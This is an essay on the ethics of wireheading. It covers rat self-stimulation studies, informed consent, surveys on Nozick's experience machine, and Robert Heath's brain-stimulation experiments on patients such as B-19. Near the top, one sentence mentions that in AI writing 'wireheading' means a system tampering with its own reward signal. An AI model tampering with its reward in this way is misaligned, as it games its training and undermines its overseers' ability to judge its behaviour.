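# Consent and Wireheading: Changing People's Mental States Without Their Agreement

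## Wireheading, consent and manipulation

Wireheading means producing pleasure or contentment by acting directly on the brain, with an electrode, a drug or a redesign of the nervous system, so that the feeling no longer depends on events in the person's life. The word comes from science fiction and the idea from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Wireheading as a whole way of life is still hypothetical, but people's mental states have already been changed without their agreement. Psychiatrists have kept patients asleep for days, and courts have authorised drugs that patients refused. Philosophers have also proposed altering entire populations. These practices and proposals raise the moral question of whether it is wrong to change what people feel, how they sleep or what they experience without their genuine consent. They also raise the question of whether the many priorities that people in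 very different societies appear to share are evidence that could settle the matter.

In writing on artificial intelligence, "wireheading" also names a system's tampering with its own reward signal; the subject here is human brains.

### The rats and the word

James Olds, an American psychologist, went to McGill University in Montreal in 1953 and set out to study a region of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but in one animal the electrode missed its target. *James Olds* (Thompson 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account of the accident. The experimenters passed a mild current into the rat's brain whenever it entered one corner of a box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. They could then lead it almost anywhere by giving it current for each step in the direction they chose. Later they withheld its food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped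 platform, with mash at the end of both arms and the current halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to the point where it received the current, stopped there every time and never reached the food.

Olds and Milner (1954) announced the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. In the experiment that became famous, rats controlled the current themselves by pressing a pedal, and each press delivered at most half a second of stimulation. With the current off, a rat pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or fewer after that. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour with the current on. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. Well-fed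 rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, enduring far more pain than hungry rats would for food.

The evidence is mixed for the popular story that a rat able to stimulate its own brain presses the pedal until it dies. Much depended on where the electrode sat. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day and also 1,000 times when it had the pedal for 24 hours, which looks like ordinary satiation. When the experimenters cut the current to Olds's first pedal-pressing rat, it tried about seven more times and went to sleep. But *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, describes rats that press for a day or more until they drop from exhaustion, and *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites a series of older studies in which rats preferred the current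 to food even when this led to starvation. The second paper also aims to refute the belief that long stimulation ruins an animal's health. Its rats received continuous current for up to six weeks, lost some weight at first and then gained it steadily. This suggests that the current is not toxic in itself, but those rats had no pedal, so the result doesn't show what an animal does when it controls the current.

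The rats are also a poor model of bliss for a deeper reason, which is that their pressing may not show pleasure. Researchers have come to read such pressing as evidence that the animal wants the current, and not necessarily that it likes it, as Murata, Maegawa and colleagues (2024) explain in *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*. Olds had taken the pressing as a sign of pleasure and, in a later article for general readers, presented the regions involved as the brain's counterparts of the good things in everyday life.

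The evidence for separating wanting from liking comes largely from facial expressions. Human infants, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can gauge enjoyment without making the animal work for a reward. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas. These rats never ate or drank on their own, yet they showed normal enjoyment when sugar solution ran into their mouths. Rats whose dopamine system was stimulated pursued and ate more food without seeming to enjoy it more. People show a similar split. In one experiment, cocaine users kept choosing the button that delivered a dose too small to feel, while insisting that both buttons gave them only salt water.

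So a creature pressing the pedal may feel craving with little pleasure. Philosophers who discuss wireheading usually stipulate that the pleasure is real, which is legitimate in a thought experiment, but Olds's pressing rates do not establish it. The pressing is also weak evidence of agreement, since the cocaine users repeatedly chose something without knowing they were choosing it.

The word "wireheading" comes from the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published under another title in January 1969, Owen Jennison is found dead in a locked Los Angeles apartment with a device plugged into his skull. He starved while it stimulated his brain's pleasure centre. It looks like suicide, but the detective, an old friend, refuses to believe Jennison would have chosen this, so the plot centres on whether he did. Niven's *Ringworld* novels add the "tasp",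 which stimulates the pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. In that fictional world, using a tasp on somebody without asking counts as a violation, even though the victim feels pleasure.

### What makes consent genuine

Rats cannot consent, but researchers at McGill were also experimenting on people. *On ‘modified human agents’*, a history of American neuroscience in the period, discusses the discovery of the reward centres alongside the projects of Donald Hebb and Ewen Cameron, who headed psychology and psychiatry at McGill. Their work later became well known in the history of brainwashing research. A written standard for experiments on people already existed. In August 1947, American judges set out the ten principles of the Nuremberg Code in their judgment of German doctors tried for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. The first principle is that the subject's voluntary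 consent is "absolutely essential". Under this principle, the subject must have the legal capacity to consent, choose freely, without force, fraud, deceit or duress, and understand the experiment well enough to decide.

The Code dealt with research. Rules for ordinary medical treatment developed separately, many of them in American courts, and a 1957 California judgment brought the phrase "informed consent" into law. The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp later gave the idea its most influential theoretical form in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). On their account, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. They require substantial rather than complete understanding and freedom because no patient understands everything about an operation and nobody decides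 free of all influence.

Most later writing uses the same three conditions under slightly different names. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. It can differ from one decision to another, so someone with dementia may be able to choose a meal but not weigh up brain surgery. It can also vary with the time of day, and the same person may do better in the morning than at night. The information condition covers what is proposed, its main risks and the alternatives. Voluntariness means that the agreement does not result from force or manipulation.

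When these conditions hold, consent changes what other people may do. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* describes this kind of consent as the waiver of a right, which releases somebody from a duty to leave us alone in some respect. He calls behaviour non-consensual when the agent needs another person's valid consent and lacks it. Some ways of changing how people feel don't need consent. For example, nobody thinks a friend should ask before telling a joke. To object to wireheading a stranger on grounds of consent, one must therefore hold that people have some right over their own minds that an electrode infringes and a joke does not.

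Consent can be missing in several ways, and they differ morally:

- A woman tells her dentist that she does not want a sedative, and he injects it anyway. She has refused.
- A host stirs vodka into the fruit punch and tells nobody. His guests might have said yes, but he never sought their agreement.
- A man in a borrowed uniform says he is a police officer, and a householder lets him in. Her agreement rests on deception.
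- A cyclist lies unconscious after a crash. She cannot consent to anything, and the ambulance crew treats her on the assumption that she would want to live.

Hardly anyone blames the ambulance crew, so acting without consent is not always wrong. An argument that relies on the lack of consent therefore has to explain why the case at hand is more like the dentist's than the crew's. The host's position is weaker than he may think, because if his guests had been likely to agree, he could have asked them.

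Deception is the hardest of these to define, because lies range from trivial to serious. Dougherty begins with an American case in which Ana Margarita Martinez learned that her husband, Juan Pablo Roque, had been a Cuban spy all along. She sued Cuba, arguing in part that she would never have consented to sex had she known. A Florida court awarded her millions of dollars, but Cuba did not contest the suit, so the award shows little about whether her argument was right.

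There are two competing ways to decide such cases. On the first, consent is invalid if the person receiving it breaks an important duty to the person giving it, for instance by lying about the risks of a clinical trial. This fits the common intuition that it matters where a false belief came from. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which duties are important enough. A buyer may pretend to be less keen on a car than she is and still make a valid deal, but a seller may not lie about the car's critical features. For medicine, Dougherty suggests starting with the doctor's duty to disclose, since a duty to disclose a risk already rules out lying about it or concealing it.

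The other approach starts from what a person must know in order to consent. On this view, a patient who swallows a tranquilliser believing it is a vitamin has not consented, whether his doctor lied to him or the factory accidentally mixed up the labels. Many people find that hard to accept, because a doctor who lies seems to do something different from a doctor whom the label also fooled. The reply is that the doctors differ in how much they are to blame, but the patient's consent is missing in both cases. The two approaches mostly agree about covert changes to somebody's mind, because a person who does not know that anything is happening has not authorised it, and whoever arranged the secrecy has usually broken a duty. They differ on partial disclosure, as do ordinary people, many of whom still count an agreement obtained by deceit as consent.

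Wireheading makes the information condition unusually hard to meet. A doctor can describe the procedure, its risks and what other users report, but a person who has never felt permanent contentment has little to compare it with. The state may also weaken the power to withdraw, as it does for Niven's addicts. People may come to approve of a change only after undergoing it. This later approval is not consent, and it is doubtful evidence that the change was good, because the change itself may have produced the approval. For example, a drug that makes people content could also make them content with having received it.

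### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The voluntariness condition depends on distinguishing acceptable influence from coercion and manipulation. A daughter might think that her widowed father, who has stopped eating properly, should take an antidepressant. If she explains what the drug does, how often it helps and what the side effects are, she is using persuasion, because she offers reasons and leaves him to judge them. If she says that he will not see his grandchildren until he takes it, she coerces him. Dougherty describes a coerced action as one that the person does not otherwise want to perform and performs only to escape the threat. If she tells him that the tablet is for his blood pressure, or waits until he is exhausted and tearful before raising the subject, she manipulates him, getting the decision she wants by deceiving him or bypassing his reasoning.

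She might also crush the tablet into his coffee. This is none of the three, because he makes no decision for her to influence. It is a covert intervention, a change made to a person who does not know about it. It is also a compulsory intervention, one that goes ahead whether or not the person agrees. Compulsory interventions can be open, as when a nurse gives an injection under a court order.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The definition in terms of bypassing reason has trouble with influences that are neither arguments nor tricks. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works through disgust, yet it may bring a smoker's feelings closer to the facts. A shopkeeper who puts fruit at eye level gives no reason to buy it, and most customers would not mind if they knew. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, the deliberate planting of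 mistaken beliefs or misplaced emotions. That definition leaves out a relative who gets her way through endless but truthful reproach. Others define it as pressure too mild to count as coercion, which covers the reproach but is a poor fit for the lie about blood pressure, since the lie doesn't pressure anyone. The word may cover several things. Faden and Beauchamp accept that some manipulation leaves a choice substantially free, so consent is not void merely because someone manipulated the patient.

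It is also hard to say where coercion begins. A prison governor offers an inmate earlier release if he accepts a drug that dampens aggression. This looks like an offer that adds to the inmate's options if he had no claim to early release, but it is a threat to withhold what was already his if he was due for release anyway. Whether the governor coerces him depends on what the inmate was already entitled to, so people who disagree about that will disagree about whether he was coerced.

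A change that works directly on the brain is not manipulative merely because of how it works. An electrode in the reward system seems like an extreme case of manipulation because it gives the person no reasons, but neither does an antidepressant that a patient has asked for, or a general anaesthetic. In those cases the patient used her reason beforehand, in deciding to have the treatment. The objection to imposing such a change therefore has to rest on the missing decision or on the state it produces.

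### Whether the state is good and whether imposing it is wrong

Judging the state itself requires some view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it standard to divide such views into three kinds. Hedonism holds that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants, or on many versions what he would want if he were well informed. Objective-goods theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. If Niven's Jennison felt real bliss, a hedonist must say that his last weeks went very well while they lasted and regret mainly that they ended. An objective-goods theorist will think they went badly throughout.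 A desire theorist's answer depends on what he wanted, and the split between wanting and liking complicates it. A man who craves the current without enjoying it gets what he wants at every press, but gains nothing by the hedonist's measure. The usual test of these theories is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of perfect illusion.

A theory of welfare doesn't by itself settle whether one person may impose a good state on another. An adult who refuses antibiotics for pneumonia would benefit from them on any theory of welfare, but doctors in most countries must still respect her refusal if she has capacity. John Stuart Mill held a form of hedonism and also argued, in *On Liberty* (1859), that a person's own good never justifies compelling him. That position is harder to defend for a hedonist who thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most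 pleasure. He can object to compulsory bliss only because of its bad effects, such as fear, error and abuse, so he would have no objection if someone could remove them. Someone who believes people have a right over their own minds would still object, even if she agreed completely with him about how pleasant the wire is.

Someone can also think the wire is bad for people and still think they should be free to choose it, as many people think about heavy drinking. Judging whether the altered state is good for the person therefore requires a separate argument from judging whether imposing it is wrong.

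Whether common values can answer either question is partly an empirical matter. A survey can show that most people value happiness, and perhaps that most value running their own lives, but not that they are right to. The two values also conflict when imposing happiness on people reduces their control over their own lives.

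## The experience machine, chosen and imposed

Robert Nozick's test of hedonism lets people refuse artificial happiness. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank with electrodes attached. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to make each new choice. Inside the tank, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether we would plug in for life, and expects us to refuse.

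Unlike a wire in the brain's reward system, the machine also supplies convincing appearances of friends, work and adventures. Even so, a later experiment with a pill casts doubt on whether everyone who turns down the machine would also turn down the wire.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And the machine confines us to a world that humans made, with no contact with any deeper reality. He then imagines other machines that might fill these gaps. A transformation machine would make a coward brave before he plugged in, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results he would have produced himself. Nozick thinks something would still be missing,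 because the machines would live our lives for us.

Nozick revised the case in *The Examined Life* (1989). The choice is now whether to plug in for the rest of one's life, with no breaks. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, a random device can supply surprises, and users forget having plugged in. Nozick asks whether a life on the machine would be the best there is, or would at least tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. He doesn't object to a short visit. He argues that few of us think such a life would be best, because we would not wish our children a happy life that rested on deceptions they never detected. He describes someone proud of his art and his family, although the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. Nozick also suggests that a person on the machine would no longer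 make choices, and certainly not free ones.

### The argument against hedonism

The argument that philosophers have drawn from the case runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, a life on the machine would be better for most people than the life they would otherwise lead, because it would contain more pleasure.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the great majority of reasonable people prefer a real life to the machine.
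3. The best explanation of this preference is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality does make a life better for the person living it.
5. Hedonism is therefore false.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) separate the claim about what people prefer from the claim about why they prefer it, since an experiment might refute either one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the step from what people value to what is valuable is invalid as a strict deduction. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that somebody who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The article therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which fails if someone finds a better explanation.

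Nozick says that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. His view therefore doesn't depend on how many people would refuse the machine. He treats people's reactions as evidence of that importance, but they can be bad evidence. For decades, few philosophers worried that these reactions might be unreliable. Dan Weijers, a New Zealand philosopher, listed 28 scholars who treated the case as a successful refutation, and he did not claim the list was complete.

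### How many people refuse, and why

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports surveys of first-year marketing and philosophy students from August 2012. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred to live in reality. The philosophy students did not differ significantly from the marketing students.

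Weijers also asked for reasons and sorted the answers. About 34 per cent of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 per cent found the machine frightening or unnatural, and 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a complaint that Nozick's 1989 version avoids. The encyclopedia reasonably objects to counting "unnatural" as a misreading, since Nozick's own reasons for refusing include the artificiality of the machine's world. Weijers concedes that people may also invent reasons after the fact. Excluding the people who rejected part of the story still leaves about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances.

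Professional philosophers give much the same answer. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine and about 13 per cent said they would. Their training probably doesn't make their answers better evidence than laypeople's. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the case, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople misread or ignored the story when giving their reasons. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son", though the question was only about what would be good for the person choosing.

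In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven gave people a short version of Nozick's case, and 71 per cent refused the machine while 29 per cent accepted. When they replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so according to the encyclopedia it is a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should fit the circumstances. That makes it more useful for judging wireheading, which also changes feelings and leaves the world as it was. People's widespread refusal of the machine therefore doesn't necessarily mean they would refuse wireheading. But some of the increase may only reflect how ordinary it is to swallow a pill, which wouldn't apply to an electrode.

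### Status quo bias

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that they were already in an experience machine. In his scenario, a stranger comes to their door and explains that neurophysiologists had plugged them into it by mistake, and that a computer program produced everything they have ever experienced. They can return to their real life or stay connected, in which case the operators will remove their memory of the conversation. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022), a student essay, reproduces the wording.

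De Brigard gave each of three versions of the scenario to 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave the machine when they were told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when told they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and 50 per cent when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. With groups this small, the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. In a follow-up, De Brigard told participants that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and Ross reports that 59 per cent stayed.

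The 13 per cent who chose reality were responding to the prison version, in which they imagined both that they were already connected and that their real life was miserable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the figure simply as the share who chose reality once they imagined themselves already connected. The version with no description of real life is the fairest comparison with Nozick's case.

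De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Experiments outside philosophy support the idea of such a bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites a study that gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. Only about 10 per cent did, although random allocation should have left about half preferring the other gift. If people prefer their current lives because of the same bias, their refusal of Nozick's offer is weak evidence about the value of reality.

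The bias can't explain everything, however. About 84 per cent of people outside the machine refused to enter. If the bias were the only cause, about 84 per cent of people who imagined themselves inside would have stayed, and if only contact with reality mattered, about 84 per cent would have left. When they knew nothing about their real life, 46 per cent stayed and 54 per cent left, which falls between the two predictions. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys in different countries.

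Basil Smith, who criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011, thought that much of the attachment was rational. When he told a mixed group of people in two countries that leaving meant starting a new life, 71 per cent chose to stay. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, describes Smith's explanation as a rational preference for keeping things of value, such as particular people and places. Someone who would rather keep their own friends than replace them with equally pleasant new ones isn't obviously confused.

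Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found evidence that other people matter a great deal to the choice. He offered 140 American online workers a permanent place in a machine that gave a far more enjoyable life among improved copies of the people they liked. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42 per cent chose to accept. He told another 101 participants that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach for good, and 68 per cent accepted. Staying in reality now meant losing those people, while the machine would supply copies of them. Much of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be attachment to the people in it. This only partly helps the hedonist, because someone who wants his actual friends, and would not accept perfect copies, still cares about more than how his life feels.

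### Removing the bias from both sides

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard's reversal biases people towards the machine, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers had already raised this objection and written a case to avoid it, in which a stranger called Boris discovers that he has been switching between reality and an experience machine all his life, spending half his time in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. When asked which choice would be best for Boris himself, about 55 per cent of some 80 students chose the machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used such results to deny that most people share Nozick's intuition.

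Weijers had altered other things too, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from balancing Boris's past. An earlier run of his experiment in 2011 gives some idea. About 60 per cent of 124 students thought Boris should connect when he had already spent half his life in the machine, compared with 48 per cent of 93 when he had only received an offer. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

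Rowland's main criticism is that Boris's machine life is also far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone can believe that reality is good in itself and still choose the machine for him, if she thinks so much extra pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this view, since 87 per cent preferred the machine to prison but only half preferred it to Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy and long, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose the real life for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

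The survey did not let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist ought to say. According to the encyclopedia, this omission severely undermines the result. Rowland has a partial answer, because participants also explained their choices and only one of the 73 indicated having no preference. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) also object, in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, that people judge badly when one option includes an extra good with no drawback. Someone almost certain that only pleasure matters might still choose reality in case it matters too, since they would lose no pleasure by doing so.

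Rowland's survey is stronger evidence that people give reality some weight than that they give it a lot of weight. Boris's original case suggests that about half would give up reality for a large gain in pleasure. This result is still a problem for hedonism, which gives reality no weight of its own, but it doesn't support Nozick's expectation that hardly anyone would make the trade. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) maintains his earlier position and adds the example of virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

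### When nobody asked first

De Brigard's students had to imagine that somebody had put them in the machine without asking. In the scenario, a stranger comes to the door and apologises because the operators had meant to connect someone else. Boris never agreed to be switched between the machine and real life either. Many participants still favoured the machine, so the lack of consent may not have troubled them.

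But De Brigard's students were answering a question about what to do next. Suppose a hospital sends two newborn babies home with the wrong parents, and one of them finds out at thirty. He may well want to stay with the family he knows, even though the hospital wronged him. The students could also have wanted to stay and still thought that the operators owed them compensation. To learn whether people mind the missing consent, an experimenter would have to ask separately whether the operators had done wrong, and whether connecting people on purpose would have been acceptable.

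The surveys also give a reason to distrust approval given afterwards. Only 16 per cent of Weijers's students accepted Nozick's offer from the outside. Among people who imagined they were already inside, 46 per cent of De Brigard's students chose to stay when they knew nothing about their real life, and 71 per cent of Smith's participants chose to stay when leaving meant starting again. Plugging everyone in before asking for their approval would probably produce far more of it than asking first, but the exact difference is uncertain because the surveys used different wording and samples.

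On either explanation, people wish to stay in the machine because they were connected to it. If the wish comes from status quo bias, imposing the machine created the bias in its favour. If Smith is right and people reasonably want to keep their friends and homes, their reasons for staying may be good, but they formed those attachments only after the operators had connected them without asking.

A decision to stay might count as consent to what follows, though it can't authorise what came before. De Brigard's students learn where they are, and nobody threatens them, but in his basic version they learn nothing about their real life, so they know only one of the two options. They also can't withdraw later, because the operators erase their memory of the conversation. A woman who was unhappy a week later wouldn't know she had chosen to stay.

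Weijers's paper on intuitive biases describes a better-informed choice, called the Trip to Reality. A philosopher takes a pill, leaves the machine and looks around. The real world is slightly duller than the one she knew. Most of her friends are in machines or don't exist, and she learns from a few conversations that her father isn't the man she knows as "Dad". She then decides whether to go back for good. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's case, though he bases this on his experience of presenting the two cases, not on a survey. Someone who returns has at least seen both lives. Attachments she formed in the machine still affect her judgment, but people's attachments to the place where they grew up affect theirs too, so this alone can't make her consent worthless.

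Boris's case is even weaker evidence of agreement, because participants were advising a stranger. Nearly half would have advised him the other way, so anyone who acted on the majority's opinion without asking Boris would have seriously risked misjudging his wishes.

### From refusing the machine to condemning its imposition

Most of this debate concerns whether the machine would be good for the person using it. Whether people would choose something for themselves does not settle whether others may impose it on them. Even if most people would refuse the machine, that alone would not show that imposing it on them is wrong. For example, a man who would not voluntarily give a tenth of his income to the public treasury may have no just complaint when the law taxes him. People can also have a serious complaint about the imposition of something they want, as when a woman's parents sign the marriage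 register on her behalf, even though she wants to marry the man.

One argument against imposing the machine is that if it is bad for people, imposing it makes them worse off, which is wrong. This works well enough for someone whose life is going well. It fails for someone in constant pain, because the experiments suggest at most that reality is one good among others, and enough relief could outweigh it. Miserable people are also the ones a kind person would be most tempted to plug in. In his 2018 survey, Weijers found that participants who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to accept the machine. The finding is tentative because he tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number. Even if it holds, the fact that some unhappy people want the machine is a reason to ask them before plugging them in.

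The appeal to harm also doesn't cover people who would gladly have agreed to enter the machine. Suppose an engineer plugs in one such man overnight without asking. The man gets what he would have chosen, and on his own view of a good life he has lost nothing. If the engineer still did something wrong, as most people would probably think, it must be because the engineer made a decision that was the man's to make, not because the machine is bad for him.

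If Anna actually says no, plugging her in overrides her decision, whether or not her reasons were good. Her refusal still counts even if status quo bias makes it poor evidence about her welfare, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses out of dislike of change. If she has misunderstood the offer, as many of Weijers's students apparently did, someone can explain it again and ask her once more.

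The surveys matter more when a person can't say whether they agree. An ambulance crew can assume that an unconscious cyclist would agree to treatment. Nobody could assume the same about the machine, because 84 per cent of Weijers's students and 58 per cent of his later online sample turned it down. The 53 per cent acceptance rate for Hindriks and Douven's pill is also too low to justify assuming agreement. The surveys therefore remove one possible excuse for imposing the machine, but they don't show that every imposition is wrong.

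Nozick doesn't argue that our refusal to enter the machine justifies a ban on imposing it. He comes closest at the end of the 1974 passage, which concerns animals. He says that until we know what matters to people besides experience, and know that it doesn't also apply to animals, we can't reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them. His later remark about losing free choice doesn't supply the missing argument either, because people who enter voluntarily also lose it.

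A hedonist can oppose imposing the machine, even though she thinks it would be wonderful for people, if she also believes that people have a right over their own minds. She then has to accept that someone can wrong a person while making that person's life better. A milder example is a neighbour who lets himself into a flat every afternoon, naps on the sofa and leaves no trace. He wrongs the tenant even if she never finds out and loses nothing by it.

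A hedonistic utilitarian judges acts only by the pleasure and pain they produce. To object to connecting people without their consent, he has to point to bad effects, such as the mistake in De Brigard's story, where the operators connected the wrong person. In Nozick's 1989 version, the providers are trustworthy and users don't remember entering. If we also suppose that the machines never fail, the operators connect people in secret and nobody outside suffers, he has no objection left.

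The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a hedonistic utilitarian should usually stay out of the machine, because from outside she could convince two or more others to enter and so produce more happiness than by entering alone. By the same reasoning, she should prefer forcing people in to persuading them, if force has no bad effects of its own. If Weijers's students are typical, only about one person in six would accept an honest offer of Nozick's machine, whereas force could connect everybody.

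Rejecting hedonism doesn't guarantee people a right to refuse either. Someone who believes that contact with reality makes life better, and that we should improve people's lives whether or not they agree, would have a reason to pull contented users out of their machines by force. Those users would include the 46 per cent of De Brigard's students who asked to stay when they knew nothing about the life outside.

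## Electrodes in the brain's reward system

Doctors have been putting electrodes into the reward regions of people's brains since 1950. They gave some patients a button to control the current, and one man protested each time they took the button away. These patients are the closest anyone has come to being a wirehead, although none of them lived in constant bliss. Most were seriously ill, and the current sometimes changed what they wanted, so their doctors had to decide which of their wishes to follow.

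### Heath's patients at Tulane

Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and ran it until 1980. According to *The Tulane Electrical Brain Stimulation Program* (Baumeister, 2000), the department began its work with electrodes in 1950 and used them in about 100 patients over three decades. Heath began with schizophrenia, which he regarded as a disorder of emotion, and later tried the method on other conditions. He was particularly interested in the septal region, deep in the frontal lobes, where Olds and Milner soon afterwards put electrodes in rats.

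Most of the patients came from the back wards of the state mental hospital, according to a 1986 book by two journalists cited in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. Heath's team drilled through their skulls with dental burrs, guided electrodes to chosen sites and left them there, at first for days and later for years. Heath first recorded which regions were active when a patient felt rage, fear or pleasure, then stimulated those regions. He claimed that current in the septal region could lift depression and stop delusions or homicidal mania, sometimes for a long time. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, a 2021 review, confirms that patients felt pleasure but describes the therapeutic results as unfavourable. Early patients also had high rates of complications, including infections and seizures. In other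 experiments, Heath (1961) injected chemicals into deep brain regions in cats, monkeys and people.

In 1963 his group published two accounts of patients who controlled the current themselves. One concerned a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "Altering Brain Function" Becomes "Mind Control"*, describe how the experimenters labelled each electrode rewarding or aversive, gave him a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrode each control activated. The experimenters had copied the design from animal studies, so they had good reason to expect particular behaviour from him. The 1963 article describes him as "clearly nonnormal" and does not state that he consented or understood the purpose. Journals of the time seldom expected authors to report consent, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody asked him.

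The other account, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day, and he used the septal button to keep himself awake. The other had epilepsy. The button he pressed most often made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing it even though he never quite recovered the memory and this irritated him.

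### Patient B-19 and what he agreed to

Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had repeatedly been in hospital with suicidal depression. The American Psychiatric Association's manual then classified homosexuality as a sexual deviation, and Heath set out to change B-19's orientation. *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes septal stimulation that produced pleasure, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, which Moan and Heath then used to start heterosexual arousal and behaviour.

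B-19 could control the stimulation himself for limited periods. In one three-hour session he stimulated his septal region 1,200 times, or about seven times a minute, far slower than the fastest of Olds's rats. In other sessions he did so 900 and 1,500 times. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever Heath's team took the unit away. Heath then showed him a heterosexual pornographic film. Later, Heath paid a woman $50 to have sex with him in a curtained laboratory while the team stimulated his brain and recorded its activity from the next room.

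Heath said that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein criticised the work for its lack of controls and accused Heath of reading what he wanted into the data, and a later review also casts doubt on the claim of lasting change. If the treatment had worked as Heath said, he would have used artificial pleasure to give a man new desires, which goes further than making him happy. B-19's later satisfaction with those desires would hardly show that he had been free to refuse them.

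B-19 agreed to take part while he was in police custody for possessing marijuana. It is unclear from Scientific American's account what Heath told him, whether agreeing affected the criminal case, or whether he could have stopped later. If his release depended on the electrodes, then, as with the prison governor's inmate, whether this was coercion depends on whether he was due to go free anyway, which a frightened young man might not have known. And if he accepted the electrodes in the hope that they would relieve his depression, that did not amount to agreeing to let a psychiatrist alter whom he desired.

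Patients from the back wards were in an even weaker position. The hospital controlled where they lived and when they could leave, and they probably worried about what would happen if they refused. According to the two journalists, Heath was kind to his patients. His kindness may have made them more likely to agree, but it is not evidence that they understood the experiments.

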